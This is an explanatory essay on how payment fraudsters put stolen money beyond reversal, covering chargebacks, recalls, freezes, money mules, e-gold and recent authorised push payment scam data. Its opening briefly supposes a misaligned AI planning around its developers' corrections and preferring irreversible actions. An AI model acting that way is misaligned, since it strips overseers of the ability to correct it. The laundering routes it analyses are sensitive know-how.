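# How fraudsters move money beyond reversal, and whether a misaligned AI would do the same

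## How a payment is reversed, and when it can no longer be

In payment fraud, a thief either gets into someone's account and sends the money out, or talks the owner into sending it. Banks can reverse some of these payments, so a good part of the thief's work is moving the stolen money somewhere the bank cannot reach.

In a hypothetical case, a thief breaks into a small firm's online banking on a Monday morning and sends €10,000 to an account at another bank. If the bookkeeper spots the payment before lunch and calls the firm's bank, it asks the other bank to return the money. The €10,000 is still in the account, so the firm gets it back. If she doesn't spot the payment until Tuesday, the firm's bank sends the same request, but by then the account holds only €12, and the second bank answers that there is nothing to return.

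Fraudsters know how payments are reversed and choose routes that make reversal difficult. The question is whether a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, would similarly plan around its developers' corrections and prefer actions that nobody can undo.

### Pull and push payments

In a push payment, such as a wire or instant transfer, the payer tells her own bank to send the money. In a pull payment, such as a card payment or direct debit, the payee's bank draws the money from the payer's account. Nacha's *How ACH Works*, a guide to the batch network that carries many American salaries and bills, gives payroll as the common example of a push and an insurance premium as the common example of a pull.

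Pull payments are easier to reverse than push payments, mainly because a bank is liable if the recipient can't repay. A merchant accepts cards through a bank, called the acquirer, which the card network's rules make responsible for the merchant's sales. If a cardholder disputes a sale and wins, the network can take the money from the acquirer even if the merchant no longer has it. The bank that receives a push payment usually gives no such guarantee for its customer, so once the customer has emptied the account, there is generally nobody else to collect from.

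Instant payments are harder to reverse. *The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, Regulation E, and Instant Payment Services* (Benton, 2025) lists both American instant systems, the Federal Reserve's FedNow and the banks' own RTP, as push-only and irrevocable, with a limit of $10 million per payment as of September 2025. The recipient can spend the money at once. *Combating Authorized Push Payment Scams in Fast Payment Systems* (Toh, 2024) concludes that by the time a victim realises what has happened, the funds are probably gone.

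### Chargeback, recall and freeze

A chargeback is the card networks' procedure for pulling a disputed payment back from the merchant's bank. Suppose a thief uses a stolen card number on a website. The cardholder sees the purchase on her statement and tells her bank, the issuer. The April edition of Visa's rules (Visa, 2024) gives the issuer 120 calendar days from the processing of the sale to dispute fraud in which nobody presented a physical card. The issuer has to certify that the cardholder denies making or authorising the purchase. It opens the dispute with a financial message that claims the disputed amount, so the merchant's side is without the money while the dispute is argued.

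The acquirer then has 30 days to contest the dispute. It might show that the goods went to the cardholder's verified address, or that the purchase matches two older ones from the same device, neither of which the issuer reported as fraud. The issuer has 30 days to accept or reject this evidence. If the issuer rejects it, the acquirer has 10 days to take the case to arbitration. Together, these limits can keep a sale in doubt for about 190 days before any arbitration begins. A bank that misses its deadline loses the case, and if it then fails to pay, Visa moves the money itself.

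Some card payments cannot be charged back as fraud. The issuer generally cannot claim fraud on an online purchase if its own security check confirmed the cardholder's identity. The same edition of the rules also added an important exclusion for cryptocurrency. For disputes processed from 19 October 2024, Visa bars a fraud claim by a cardholder who took part in buying cryptocurrency and later says that someone deceived her into sending it to a fraudster, presumably because the seller delivered what she ordered and the theft happened afterward.

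A recall is a weaker remedy, in which the sending bank asks the receiving bank to return a transfer already made. The European Payments Council's *SEPA Credit Transfer Scheme Rulebook* (2024) sets out the procedure for euro transfers in the Single Euro Payments Area (SEPA). The customer can report a problem, but only the sending bank can issue the recall, and only for a duplicate payment, a technical error or fraud. It has 10 banking days to issue the recall in the first two cases and 13 months for fraud. If the recall arrives before settlement, the clearing system cancels the payment. Otherwise it forwards the recall to the receiving bank, which has 15 banking days to answer.

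What the receiving bank may do in those 15 days depends on national law and on its contract with the customer. Some banks can debit the account immediately. Others must first get the account holder's permission, even if the account holder is the suspected thief. The bank can refuse the recall if the account holds too little money or no longer exists, or if the account holder says no. It must also refuse if the account holder doesn't reply. The sending bank can request only one recall per transfer.

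CFONB's *SEPA Credit Transfer Reversal AOS Short Presentation* (2025), from the French banking industry's standards body, describes a recall as "a request for refund", which the other bank may turn down. The European Payments Council's *Clarification Paper on SEPA Credit Transfer and SEPA Instant Credit Transfer Scheme* (2025) gives the same time limits for instant transfers, so the answer to a recall can take three weeks even when the payment arrived almost immediately. A customer who typed in the wrong account number is in an even weaker position, because the recipient alone decides whether to return the money. Her bank can forward her request, but it has to warn her that she may not get the money back.

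The third procedure, a freeze, stops money leaving an account but doesn't settle who eventually gets it. A receiving bank can freeze an account on its own initiative when the pattern of payments looks like laundering, or at the request of the police. The FBI Internet Crime Complaint Center's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* describes the American version for transfers to domestic accounts. The victim files a complaint, and if the case meets the criteria, an FBI team sends the transaction details to a contact at the recipient bank and asks for a freeze. The bank then responds, with no stated deadline. Meanwhile, the victim is supposed to ask her own bank for a recall and a letter of indemnity, a promise to cover any losses the receiving bank might suffer by returning the money.

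According to the FBI, this process froze $507 million of the $833 million in losses reported in 2025, a "recovery rate" of 61%. The amount that victims got back could be a good deal lower.

### Why anyone wants a payment to be final

Settlement finality is the point after which a payment system's rules no longer let anyone undo a payment. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Standards for Central Counterparties* (2012) define final settlement as an "irrevocable and unconditional transfer", or the discharge of an obligation. These standards concern clearing houses in financial markets, but the idea is the same for an ordinary bank transfer. After that point, the money can come back only through a new payment in the other direction, and a successful recall produces such a payment.

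Final settlement helps thieves in a way, but banks have good reason to want it, because it protects them when another bank fails. Suppose a bank receives €1 million for a customer at noon and lets him spend it, while the sending bank can still take the payment back until the next morning. Until then, the receiving bank is exposed to the sending bank, much as if it had made a loan. If the sending bank fails overnight and its administrators take the payment back, the receiving bank has to replace €1 million that its customer has already spent. With thousands of payments a day, one failure could cause other banks to fail. The Reserve Bank of Australia therefore wants settlement to become final on the intended day, and warns that delaying it until the next day creates risk.

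A chargeback takes the money back from the merchant but usually leaves the goods with whoever has them. Visa (2026) counted 106 million disputes worldwide in 2025, 35% more than in 2019. *Chargebacks* (Apgar, 2026) puts the value of card transactions charged back to merchants in 2025 at $34 billion. Neither source is disinterested, since Visa published its count while launching a set of dispute tools and Mastercard sponsored Apgar's report. The totals also include quarrels over goods, billing errors, and buyers who received what they ordered and disputed the charge anyway, so they are not a measure of theft.

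Making every payment reversible would hurt honest shopkeepers as well as thieves, because both want to keep the money they receive. The rule that lets a fraud victim take her money back also lets a dishonest buyer take back money he owes, and a bank often can't tell at first which of the two is calling.

### Getting the victim's money back without getting it from the thief

Even when a payment is final between banks, the law can put the loss on a bank that has no means of recovering the money. In the United States, according to Benton, if a consumer reports in time that she did not authorise a transfer, her bank owes her a refund under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, even where it has no right to reverse its own FedNow payment. European law similarly requires the bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, often weeks before the answer to a recall is due.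 The European Payments Council therefore lets a bank keep the money from a successful recall if it has already refunded the customer.

Paying the victim out of a bank's own funds is reimbursement. Reversal takes the payment back from the account that received it. Suppose a thief steals $10,000 by an instant transfer, and leave aside fees and the cost of the investigation:

| What happens | Victim | Victim's bank | Thief |
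|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No refund and no recovery | −$10,000 | $0 | +$10,000 |
| Reversal in full | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Reimbursement, no recovery | $0 | −$10,000 | +$10,000 |
| Reimbursement, then the bank recovers $3,000 | $0 | −$7,000 | +$7,000 |

The victim recovers the full loss in three of the four rows, and in two of those the thief still profits. A country could refund every victim in full and recover nothing from thieves, so refund figures are a poor guide to whether fraud is profitable. Reimbursement takes nothing from a thief who has already been paid, but it may still reduce fraud indirectly, since a bank that bears the losses has more reason to stop the next payment.

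It also matters who made the payment. Toh notes that consumer protection laws in most jurisdictions cover only payments that the fraudster made. If a fraudster deceives someone into sending the money herself, she is the victim of an authorised push payment (APP) scam, and under such laws her case may well fall in the first row.

### Four conditions for recovery

Getting the money itself back requires four conditions to hold at the same time, so recovery fails easily. Someone has to notice the theft, someone has to be able to trace the money to where it is now, an institution that holds it has to be able and willing to act, and the value still has to be there. In the Tuesday version of the invented case, the firm noticed the theft, its bank knew exactly where the payment had gone, and the other bank answered, but recovery failed because the account was empty.

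How soon the victim notices depends mostly on the type of fraud. A bookkeeper can recognise a strange payment as soon as she sees it, whereas someone who believes she has made an investment may not complain for months. How the thief then moves the money out affects the other three conditions.

The simplest way to put stolen money beyond recall is to move it to another bank account. A money mule is a person whose account receives stolen money and passes it on, knowingly or not. Once the mule has passed it on, a recall reaches an account that no longer holds the money. The money also becomes harder to trace, because each bank sees the movements through its own accounts and may know little about what happens next. The operator of the payment system sees more, but it can lose track of money that leaves for another system. A SEPA recall applies to a single transfer and follows the path that transfer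 took, so it goes no further than the first receiving bank. Brazil has tried to overcome this limit in its own instant payment system.

Once money is withdrawn as cash, two conditions for reversing the payment no longer hold. The bank has a record of the withdrawal, and perhaps a picture from the machine, but no institution records the banknotes changing hands. No institution holds them either, so the bank has nowhere to send a request. The police may still find the cash, but the banks can do nothing more.

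A foreign wire is almost the opposite. Banks along the route keep records, and the money may well be in an identifiable account when the victim complains. But the third condition fails, because the bank that holds the money is subject to its own country's law, and a request from the victim's bank or police may have no legal force there. The FBI process described above covers only domestic accounts. Even within SEPA, where banks share a rulebook, national law affects whether a bank may debit its customer without asking. Arguing about this takes time, and the thief can use that time to empty the account if it stays open.

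Cryptocurrency can be easier to trace than cash, because most of the large coins record transfers on a public ledger, but recovering it is harder than tracing it. If the thief personally holds the secret key that controls the coins, no bank can debit an account, and the network has no ordinary procedure for recalling a transfer. An investigator may be able to watch the stolen coins sit at an address for a year without being able to seize them. A company can intervene if the thief moves the coins to an exchange, or if the coin's issuer has kept the power to block it.

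## Getting money out of bank accounts, 1978–2012: diamonds, e-gold and money mules

Long before cryptocurrency, a thief could put stolen money beyond a bank's reach by buying something valuable with it. Stanley Rifkin did this with diamonds in October 1978, and Time's *The Ultimate Heist* described the theft the following month. Rifkin was a computer consultant, and staff at the Security Pacific National Bank in Los Angeles knew his face because one of his clients serviced the bank's computers. On 25 October he talked his way into the bank's wire transfer room, learned that day's secret codes and left. Later he phoned the room, claimed to be Mike Hansen of the international division, gave the codes and ordered a transfer of $10.2 million to an account at the Irving Trust Company in New York. The bank made about 1,500 transfers a day, worth up to $4 billion in total, and nobody there noticed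 anything odd about this one.

Before he stole the money, Rifkin had arranged to spend it on diamonds. In early October he asked a reputable dealer to place a large order with Russalmaz, a Soviet company that sold diamonds from an office in Geneva. On 14 October someone calling himself Mr. Nelson of Security Pacific assured Russalmaz that the buyer could pay. Two days after the wire, the buyer's side agreed to pay $8.1 million for 43,200 carats. The bank learned of the theft from the FBI eight days after it happened.

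By then, asking for the payment back wouldn't have helped much. Russalmaz had already handed over the diamonds, so taking back its $8.1 million would only have shifted the loss to it. Rifkin struggled to find buyers. He sold twelve diamonds to a Beverly Hills jeweller for $12,000, then tried to sell more through a former business associate, who told the FBI. Agents arrested him on 5 November with about 40 packets of diamonds in a suitcase, and he later pleaded guilty. The bank recovered about $2 million, roughly the amount he hadn't spent, and expected to get the diamonds too. Time put their retail value at $13 million, which would leave the bank with a profit of nearly $5 million.

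### Revocability and traceability

*Closing the Phishing Hole* (2007) uses the Rifkin case to explain why some bank frauds succeed. Ross Anderson, a professor of security engineering at Cambridge, wrote it for a Federal Reserve conference on payment companies that aren't banks. He says most of the older wire frauds failed. A dishonest programmer might slip a payment to an accomplice overseas into the queue for SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks. The next business day his bank's books wouldn't balance, a senior manager would phone a contact at the other bank, and the police would arrest the accomplice when he came for the cash. The few thieves who succeeded found some way to "extract value from the banking system". Rifkin bought diamonds, and in another case Anderson knew of, the thieves set up a loan guarantee for a shell company.

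The FBI caught Rifkin in eleven days, so calling his fraud a success is generous, but the case does fit Anderson's narrower point. The money that stayed in the banks was recovered, while the diamonds he bought with the rest were recovered only because someone informed on him.

By 2007 the typical thief was a phisher, who used emails to lure bank customers to a copy of their bank's website and collected the passwords they typed there. British phishing losses had reached £35 million in 2006. Phishing gangs moved the money through hacked accounts or mule accounts and then out through a service such as Western Union or e-gold, an online currency. Anderson argues that thieves care more about whether a payment can be reversed than about whether it can be traced, although people had assumed that the gangs picked these services because investigators couldn't trace money through them.

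A thief wants a way of getting money out that slows recovery, even if it leaves good records, because tracing takes too long to do a gang much harm. The gang can get a drug addict to collect the cash and take the blame, so it loses very little if the police identify the collector three months later. But it loses the money if a bank's fraud department reaches the next bank within a few hours.

Anderson's first piece of evidence is that a single bank bore £30 million of the £35 million. British banks had by then made recovery routine, with front-line staff starting reversals themselves and the banks indemnifying one another. But investigators told Anderson that phishers targeted this bank because its internal controls were lax and, above all, because it was bad at getting money back. It apparently recovered about 60% of the money stolen from its customers, against 75–95% at its competitors.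 For every £1,000 moved out, a thief would keep £400 at this bank and £50–£250 at its competitors, so the same work would pay 1.6 to 8 times as much.

That would be a good reason to prefer the bank, but the figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Anderson had them second-hand, and he doesn't say whether the £35 million is what the thieves took or what the banks had lost after recoveries. If it's the loss after recoveries, the thieves took about £75 million from this bank and between £20 million and £100 million from all its competitors together. Much of the gap between £30 million and £5 million could then come from the bank's poor recovery, even if the phishers had no great preference for it. According to the slides for Anderson's talk, one gang did more than half of all phishing, so the concentration of losses at this bank may partly reflect that gang's habits.

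### Why phishers liked e-gold

The second piece of evidence is the phishers' move to e-gold. According to the indictment described in the Department of Justice's *Digital Currency Business E-Gold Indicted for Money Laundering and Illegal Money Transmitting* (2007), anyone with a valid email address could open an account. Customers bought e-gold from an exchanger with ordinary money and could then anonymously pay other account holders anywhere in the world. E-gold's owners claimed to back the currency with physical gold.

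E-gold's terms of use made customers liable for anything done with their passphrase and ruled out reversing any payment. This spared honest sellers the disputes that come with card payments. But Schear (2005), in *Financial Cryptography Update*, quotes a pseudonymous mailing-list poster who recalled that e-gold had originally marketed non-reversibility as a key benefit and found that it attracted Ponzi schemes and fraudsters.

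Investigators told Anderson that e-gold's real attraction for phishers was that the banks' recovery staff had not managed to get back any stolen money sent through it. Investigators had at first thought that phishers used e-gold because it was offshore and subpoenas couldn't reach its records. But after a raid, a tax action against its parent company and a stream of subpoenas, e-gold began to give the police information. Anderson reports that some phishers then moved to a rival called WebMoney, and apparently to banks in the Baltic states, but that e-gold remained their favourite.

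Other evidence from the time confirms that fraudsters used e-gold but is less clear about why. *E-gold Not So Bright* (Priestley, 2007) reports that the security company RSA often saw the phrase "I accept e-gold" in fraudsters' messages. According to iTnews' *Cyber-fraudsters bookmark e-gold*, RSA also noticed that some fraudsters had switched completely to WebMoney.

Anderson's argument also has a gap, because a company can answer a subpoena without knowing who its customers are. E-gold and its owners pleaded guilty in July 2008. According to the plea materials, the business had kept opening accounts without verifying anyone's identity, even though it knew that criminals were using them. The Department of Justice's *Digital Currency Business E-Gold Pleads Guilty to Money Laundering* (2008) describes this anonymity as one of the things that attracted criminals. A thief who cared only about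 staying anonymous would therefore have had little reason to leave when e-gold started to cooperate. The phishers' loyalty shows that they would tolerate a company that handed over its records, but those records may have contained little more than an email address.

The plea agreement required e-gold to verify its customers' identities and report suspicious activity, but apparently not to make payments reversible. Nobody tried that remedy at the time, though it would have tested Anderson's explanation.

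### Provisional payments at a price

Banks used to control outgoing payments much more tightly. Anderson describes the first consumer electronic banking system, which the Bank of Scotland introduced in 1984. Customers could pay only those outsiders they had nominated in writing. To set up payments for her electricity bill, a customer had to visit her branch and fill in a form with the company's name, her customer number and a monthly limit. A thief who stole her password could have sent money only to the payees she had nominated. There was little fraud, and the banks gradually relaxed the controls, then mostly dropped them during the dotcom boom.

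Anderson wants regulators to treat every electronic payment ordered by an individual as provisional, rather than bring those controls back. Payments would stay provisional until the people affected have had time to receive and check their bank statements, which he puts at 90 days or more. PayPal already kept payments provisional for 180 days, at least in principle. He thinks provisional payments would be enough for most small payments between individuals, and for businesses that deal with each other often.

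Anyone who needed a guaranteed payment would pay for the guarantee. When Anderson last bought a car, he gave his bank £40 for a bank draft, which assured the dealer that the payment wouldn't bounce. The bank had known him for over 20 years and could judge the risk cheaply. For a small amount, a good customer might get an electronic guarantee for almost nothing, perhaps just by answering a text message. Guaranteeing a payment to a company known for helping money disappear would cost much more, and a real-time guarantee would cost more than one that settled the next day.

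Anderson thought e-gold had been selling these guarantees too cheaply, because its offshore status protected it when customers bought its currency with stolen money. If e-gold had accepted only bank drafts, he argues, phishers would not have used it much. His slides propose a blunter rule, that any financial institution that sells an irrevocable instrument, including cash, for stolen funds should be liable for the loss. This would give such institutions a reason to care where the money came from.

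Anderson also wanted investigators to pay more attention to all the ways money leaves banks. Money-laundering controls at the time concentrated on the places where criminals put cash into banks, such as a pizza parlour that reported suspiciously high takings, but a phisher's money is in a bank from the start. He predicted that online criminals would eventually use any mechanism that turned a wire transfer into portable wealth.

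The proposal would burden honest recipients. Someone who sells a used car to a stranger would have to wait three months to be sure of keeping the money, or insist on a guarantee that one of them would have to pay for. If payments between banks were also provisional, the danger that settlement finality removes would return.

Rich Oliver, who managed retail payments for the Federal Reserve, raised a version of this objection at the conference in *Review and Commentary on “Closing the Phishing Hole”*. He argued that banks need appropriate finality rules to manage their own risk, as well as rules that help victims. He also disagreed that efforts to identify people had gone as far as they could. American banks were only just introducing a second proof of identity on a wide scale, and he expected biometrics to follow as they became cheaper.

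Oliver's own example is closer to Anderson's scheme than his objections suggest. In the American batch network, a consumer had 60 days to return a debit she hadn't authorised, and the bank whose customer had collected the money had to cover the refund. Oliver noted that banks that had paid once became far more careful about whom they let collect. A bank that kept tolerating bad customers could lose the right to send debits at all, which he calls the "death penalty". So the payment was revocable, a bank was liable for it, and the liability seemed to change the bank's behaviour. But this works for debits, which pull money from an account, whereas a phisher pushes money out of a hacked one.

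The other discussant, Roy DeCicco of JPMorgan Chase, agreed in his own *Review and Commentary* (2007) that recovery mattered, and noted that most large payment banks employed specialists for it. But he gave equal priority to keeping fraudulent payments out of the system. He wanted vigilant customers and a second proof of identity, such as a token that displays a constantly changing code, which he expected to thwart phishing.

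In *Moderator Remarks*, Gartner analyst Avivah Litan (2007) was less confident about the tokens. She reported attacks in which a criminal waits for the customer to log in, with whatever token or fingerprint the bank requires, and then takes over the session. She still wanted banks to check identities, but alongside fraud detection and better recovery, and she liked the idea of charging a premium for final payments.

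In Litan's surveys, consumers got back about 80% of the money they lost to phishing in 2005 and about 54% in 2006. These percentages aren't comparable to Anderson's, because they count reimbursements as well as reversed payments. When a PayPal executive asked Litan how many consumers hadn't tried to recover their money, or had used payment systems without legal protection, she couldn't break the data down that way, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's *General Discussion* (2007). The drop might therefore have little to do with how well banks were recovering money from thieves.

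### Why a stolen password isn't enough

Anderson relied on what investigators told him about thieves. Florêncio and Herley, two researchers at Microsoft, reached a similar conclusion mostly by thinking about dishonest customers. In *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010), they asked how a thief with a stolen password gets the money out. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2012) gives their fullest answer.

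Regulation E, a Federal Reserve rule, protects American consumers against electronic transfers they didn't authorise. A consumer who reports the loss within two days of discovering it bears at most $50 of it, even if she wrote her PIN on her card. Most banks waive the $50.

Suppose a password alone were enough to send money untraceably and irreversibly. Any customer could then defraud her bank without hacking anyone. If she had $10,000 in savings, she could send it to another account she secretly controlled and tell the bank that a thief had done it. The bank couldn't link the second account to her, so it couldn't prove she was lying, and it couldn't take the payment back. Regulation E would require it to refund her, leaving her with $20,000. Better login security wouldn't help, because she is the real customer and knows every password and every answer to the security questions.

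Banks offer these refunds to millions of people and stay in business. Florêncio and Herley conclude that the supposition must be false, and that a bank can't let a password alone trigger an irreversible transfer that the customer can later disown. A thief who steals the password gets the same powers over the account as the customer has online, so he can't easily make such a transfer either. Their account of how American banks treated different kinds of payment fits this:

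| Way of moving the money | Can the bank take it back? | Can the customer disown it? |
|---|---|---|
| Online transfer with a password | Usually | Easily |
| Cash from a machine | No | With difficulty, because it takes the card and the PIN, in front of a camera |
| Western Union transfer or cashier's check | No | Hardly, because it takes a personal appearance, identification and a signature |

I find no row in the table with both "no" in the second column and "easily" in the third, which is the combination a password thief wants.

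The step from the dishonest customer to the thief is the weakest part of the argument. A customer who robs her own bank does it under her own name, can't repeat it often, and risks prison if the bank connects her to the second account. A thief in another country can repeat the theft with every password he buys. So a bank might allow some irreversible transfers without many customers robbing it, and thieves could still exploit them. Florêncio and Herley also assume that banks promise refunds only for payments they can reverse, but American instant payments now come with refund promises even though they can't be reversed.

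Phishers' choice of targets is some evidence that the difficulty of getting money out matters to them. In 2007 the investment company Fidelity looked after $1.3 trillion and let customers log in with a username and password. PayPal handled $12 billion in payments that year and offered a security token to customers who wanted one. Yet 40% of phishing sites imitated PayPal, while the four largest American investment firms, including Fidelity, together accounted for less than 1% of attacks. Florêncio and Herley explain this by how hard it is to get money out. Fidelity's customers were saving and rarely paid anyone, whereas PayPal existed to let strangers pay each other. But a phisher who emails people at random also has reason to imitate a company that many of them use, so the difficulty of getting money out may not be the whole explanation.

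PayPal is an awkward case for Anderson because he praised it for keeping payments revocable for 180 days but admitted that it was a big phishing target. Presumably the phishers emptied the receiving accounts before the payments were reversed.

### The $9,000 transfer

A thief with a password can make a payment that the bank can reverse, so he needs someone else, a money mule, to turn it into an irreversible one. Florêncio and Herley explain the mule's job with a transfer of $9,000.

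The thief uses the stolen password to send $9,000 from the victim's account to the mule, who often believes that he has a real job as a "clearing agent" for a foreign firm. The mule keeps $900 as commission and sends $8,100 to the thief, for instance through Western Union. He does this in person and signs for it, so he can't later claim that somebody else made the payment. When the victim notices, her bank refunds her and the $9,000 transfer is reversed, but the $8,100 is gone. The first two columns below are Florêncio and Herley's figures. The third assumes that the bank recovers 30% of the $9,000 from the mule, a rate they suggest elsewhere as a reasonable guess.

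| | Before discovery | After a full reversal | If the bank recovers only 30% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Victim | −$9,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Banks | $0 | $0 | −$6,300 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 | −$1,800 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

The thief's gain is the same in every column. After a full reversal, it equals the mule's loss, so Florêncio and Herley say the thief really steals from the mule. The victim's money only makes the job look genuine and puts funds in the mule's account long enough for the mule to send them on.

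But mules tend to be poor, and a poor mule can't repay $8,100. Florêncio and Herley's 30% figure is a rough guess borrowed from a Federal Reserve report on fraudulent cheques, but if it is right, the banks bear more than three quarters of the loss. Their claim that mules are the true victims is therefore more accurate about who owes the money than about who ends up paying it.

Their earlier paper describes the bank's position better, as that of a lender that doesn't know it is lending. American rules at the time required banks to make many deposits available within two business days, while the victim might take weeks to notice the theft. In the meantime, the mule seemed to have $9,000. A bank that let him send it abroad risked somebody asking for it back, in which case the bank had in effect lent him the money. Florêncio and Herley suggest that before such a payment leaves, the mule's bank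 could ask the banks that had recently sent him money to check those transfers with their customers. The theft might then be discovered while the money was still in his account.

### Why mules were the bottleneck

If every theft needs a mule, the supply of mules limits the number of thefts. Florêncio and Herley collected figures suggesting that stolen passwords were plentiful. Researchers who took over Torpig, a network of infected computers, found 8,310 bank credentials in ten days, a rate of about 303,000 a year. The journalist Brian Krebs, who said he had interviewed more than 150 mules, reported that most handled a single transfer and that each was worth slightly less than $10,000 to a gang. At one transfer per mule, using all the credentials stolen through Torpig alone would have required about 300,000 mules a year. Cisco estimated that there might be as many as 10,000 stolen credentials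 for every available mule.

If that ratio were even roughly right, login security would do little to reduce theft, because banks could prevent 99% of password thefts and still leave 100 stolen passwords for each mule. Making mules harder to recruit, or catching their transfers, would reduce theft directly. Florêncio and Herley name banks' fraud detection as another possible bottleneck.

They also point to the price of stolen credentials, which sellers offered for at most 5% of the account balance, and often for far less. In one case the asking price was $500 for accounts holding $10 million. Someone who could empty the accounts would be unlikely to sell them so cheaply. The low prices therefore suggest a shortage of mules, but they come from advertisements, and Florêncio and Herley knew of no published report of anyone observing a completed sale. Buyers might also have paid little because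 so many sellers were cheats, an explanation the two researchers had proposed in earlier work. Cisco's ratio is an upper estimate from a company that sells security products. Together, these figures make a shortage of mules plausible but don't show how severe it was.

### Businesses, and victims who don't notice

Florêncio and Herley limit their argument to American consumers, and the limit matters because Regulation E doesn't protect businesses. A firm whose password is stolen may have to bear whatever its bank can't reverse. To show that banks often can, they cite five thefts that Krebs had reported:

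| Victim | Stolen | Reversed or blocked | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Global Title Services | $2,000,000 | $1,800,000 | 90% |
| Experi-Metal | $1,900,000 | $1,340,000 | 71% |
| Hillary Machinery | $801,495 | $600,000 | 75% |
| MECA | $217,000 | $147,000 | 68% |
| United Way of Massachusetts Bay | $110,000 | $110,000 | 100% |

The banks stopped or took back about 79% of the money in these cases, within the range Anderson gave for the better British banks, but about $1 million was still missing. Krebs objected to how the paper used his reporting. The blogger jabenninghoff, in *On Money Mules and Credential Theft*, largely agreed with him that small and medium-sized businesses were the main victims, and that the paper had picked thefts that banks reversed over thefts they couldn't. Five cases chosen this way can show that large reversals happened, but we can't estimate a typical recovery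 rate from them.

Florêncio and Herley's estimate of business losses also looks low. They assume that 1% of 1.25 million American businesses lose $10,000 each, which comes to $125 million a year. But $10,000 is roughly what one mule can carry, and a gang that robs a business can use many mules. The smallest theft in their own list was eleven times that amount. Krebs wrote about cases that made news, so the average theft was probably well below the million dollars or so in the table, but there is no obvious reason it should be $10,000.

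The argument also depends on victims noticing. Florêncio and Herley assume that few people would overlook a missing $1,000. They then consider a thief who tries to take $10,000 in 1,000 transfers of $10. To have an even chance of never being caught, he needs (1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup> to be at least 0.5, where *p* is the chance that someone detects any one transfer, so *p* must be below about 0.0007, or one in 1,400. This calculation assumes that a single detection ends the whole scheme. If the thief took $10 from each of 1,000 people and spread the money over several accounts, one complaint might cost him only part of it.

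The argument applies less easily to victims of APP scams, because they see nothing wrong with the payment and can't truthfully deny making it. Litan had already told the 2007 conference that consumers who fell for such scams had no recourse.

Florêncio and Herley end by saying it was good news that hackers turned from vandalism to theft, since banks had centuries of practice in stopping people from leaving with money. A thief has to get money out of the bank because he wants to keep it. Someone who only wanted to do damage could destroy the bank's records without taking any money, so a shortage of mules wouldn't slow him down.

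## Instant payments and scams the victim authorises, 2008–2026

Money mules used to have to wait before they could spend stolen money, which gave victims time to notice. Britain removed the wait in 2008 by launching Faster Payments, which now moves up to £1 million at a time between British accounts and lets the recipient spend it within seconds. *Following the Fraud* (Westmore and Owen, 2025) puts the system's 2024 traffic at 5.09 billion payments, worth £4.2 trillion. Nearly all of these were legitimate, but 96% of that year's authorised push payment (APP) scams went through Faster Payments.

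### When the victim sends the money herself

Suppose a retired teacher gets a call from a man who says he works in her bank's fraud department. He tells her that thieves have access to her account and that she must move her £10,000 to a safe one. She logs in, enters the code from her phone and sends the money to a mule's account.

The teacher can't truthfully deny ordering the payment, so her bank lacks its usual ground for refunding or reversing it. A second proof of identity doesn't protect her either, because she is the real customer and has the phone. Toh notes that a bank may detect and stop a payment made by an intruder, but will most likely carry out one the customer makes herself.

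In most countries the victim then bears the loss. Toh reports that in 2023, customers of the three largest banks on Zelle, an American network for payments between individuals, disputed more than $206 million of payments as scams. The victims bore more than 80% of the losses.

The teacher's bank can still ask the mule's bank to return whatever is left. But she first has to realise that something is wrong, and the caller has given her a good reason to think her money is safe.

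### How quickly the money leaves

Westmore and Owen studied what happens next for RUSI, a London defence and security think tank. Lloyds Banking Group funded the research and supplied the data, which covered £7.2 million that left the accounts of known mules between 17 June and 11 August 2024. They also interviewed eight experts from outside the bank. They warn that one bank's data gives only a partial picture.

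Nearly 28% of the money sent to the mule accounts left within 15 minutes, and another 25% left within the hour. Less than 15% remained after 24 hours. About 60% of the accounts were more than a year old, so checks on new customers would not have caught them.

The mules sent 57% of the money on through Faster Payments, in 7,631 payments that averaged £532. They spent nearly a fifth by debit card and withdrew 10% in cash. They moved most of the rest through transfers between accounts.

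What the banks could still do depended on the route the money took. Money sent to another account through Faster Payments was still in the banking system, where a second bank could freeze it, but cash was out of the banks' reach. Card payments have a chargeback procedure, but it didn't help the teacher, because the cardholder was now the mule, who had no reason to dispute his own purchase.

Many of the card payments were for food, drink and taxis, so some of the money probably never reached the people who ran the scams. But the largest recipient of card payments by value was a company that sends money abroad. Experts told Westmore and Owen they expected mules to use cards more as banks tightened their controls on transfers.

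Very little went straight into cryptocurrency. The mules made 94 card payments to large crypto exchanges, worth £54,049, and 17 to a smaller service, worth £4,501. Together these made up less than 1% of the £7.2 million. The share that eventually reached cryptocurrency could be a lot higher, because the data covers only the first step out of the mule's account. Money sent to another bank or a payment app could then have been used to buy cryptocurrency.

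Three app-based firms received 38% of the value that the mules sent through Faster Payments, and one of them received 20%. National figures for 2023 show a similar concentration. The smaller firms that received the most scam money, all outside the 14 largest banking groups, handled just over 8% of Faster Payments but 53% of the fraudulent ones. Several of the experts blamed weak checks on new customers, which would make it easy to open mule accounts at these firms. We therefore can't tell from the figures whether thieves also chose them for being slow to freeze money.

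### The recovery race

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a freeze can save. Let *S(t)* be the share of the stolen money that is still in the first account after time *t*, and let *T* be the time until a freeze takes effect. A freeze on that account alone can catch at most *S(T)*. For the teacher's £10,000, the RUSI figures give these limits:

| Freeze takes effect after | Most it can catch | Out of £10,000 |
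|---|---:|---:|
| 15 minutes | about 72% | £7,200 |
| One hour | about 47% | £4,700 |
| One day | under 15% | under £1,500 |

*T* includes the time the teacher takes to notice, the time her bank takes to contact the mule's bank, and the time the mule's bank takes to act. Suppose she calls her bank after ten minutes. If the two banks then take five minutes between them, they could save up to £7,200. If they take 50 minutes, they could save at most £4,700. If she doesn't call until the next day, it hardly matters whether the banks take five minutes or 50.

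In the first 15 minutes, nearly 2% of the money left the mules' accounts every minute. Between the end of the first hour and the end of the day, the average was about 0.02% a minute, so responding a minute sooner saves roughly 80 times as much money in the first 15 minutes as it does after the first hour.

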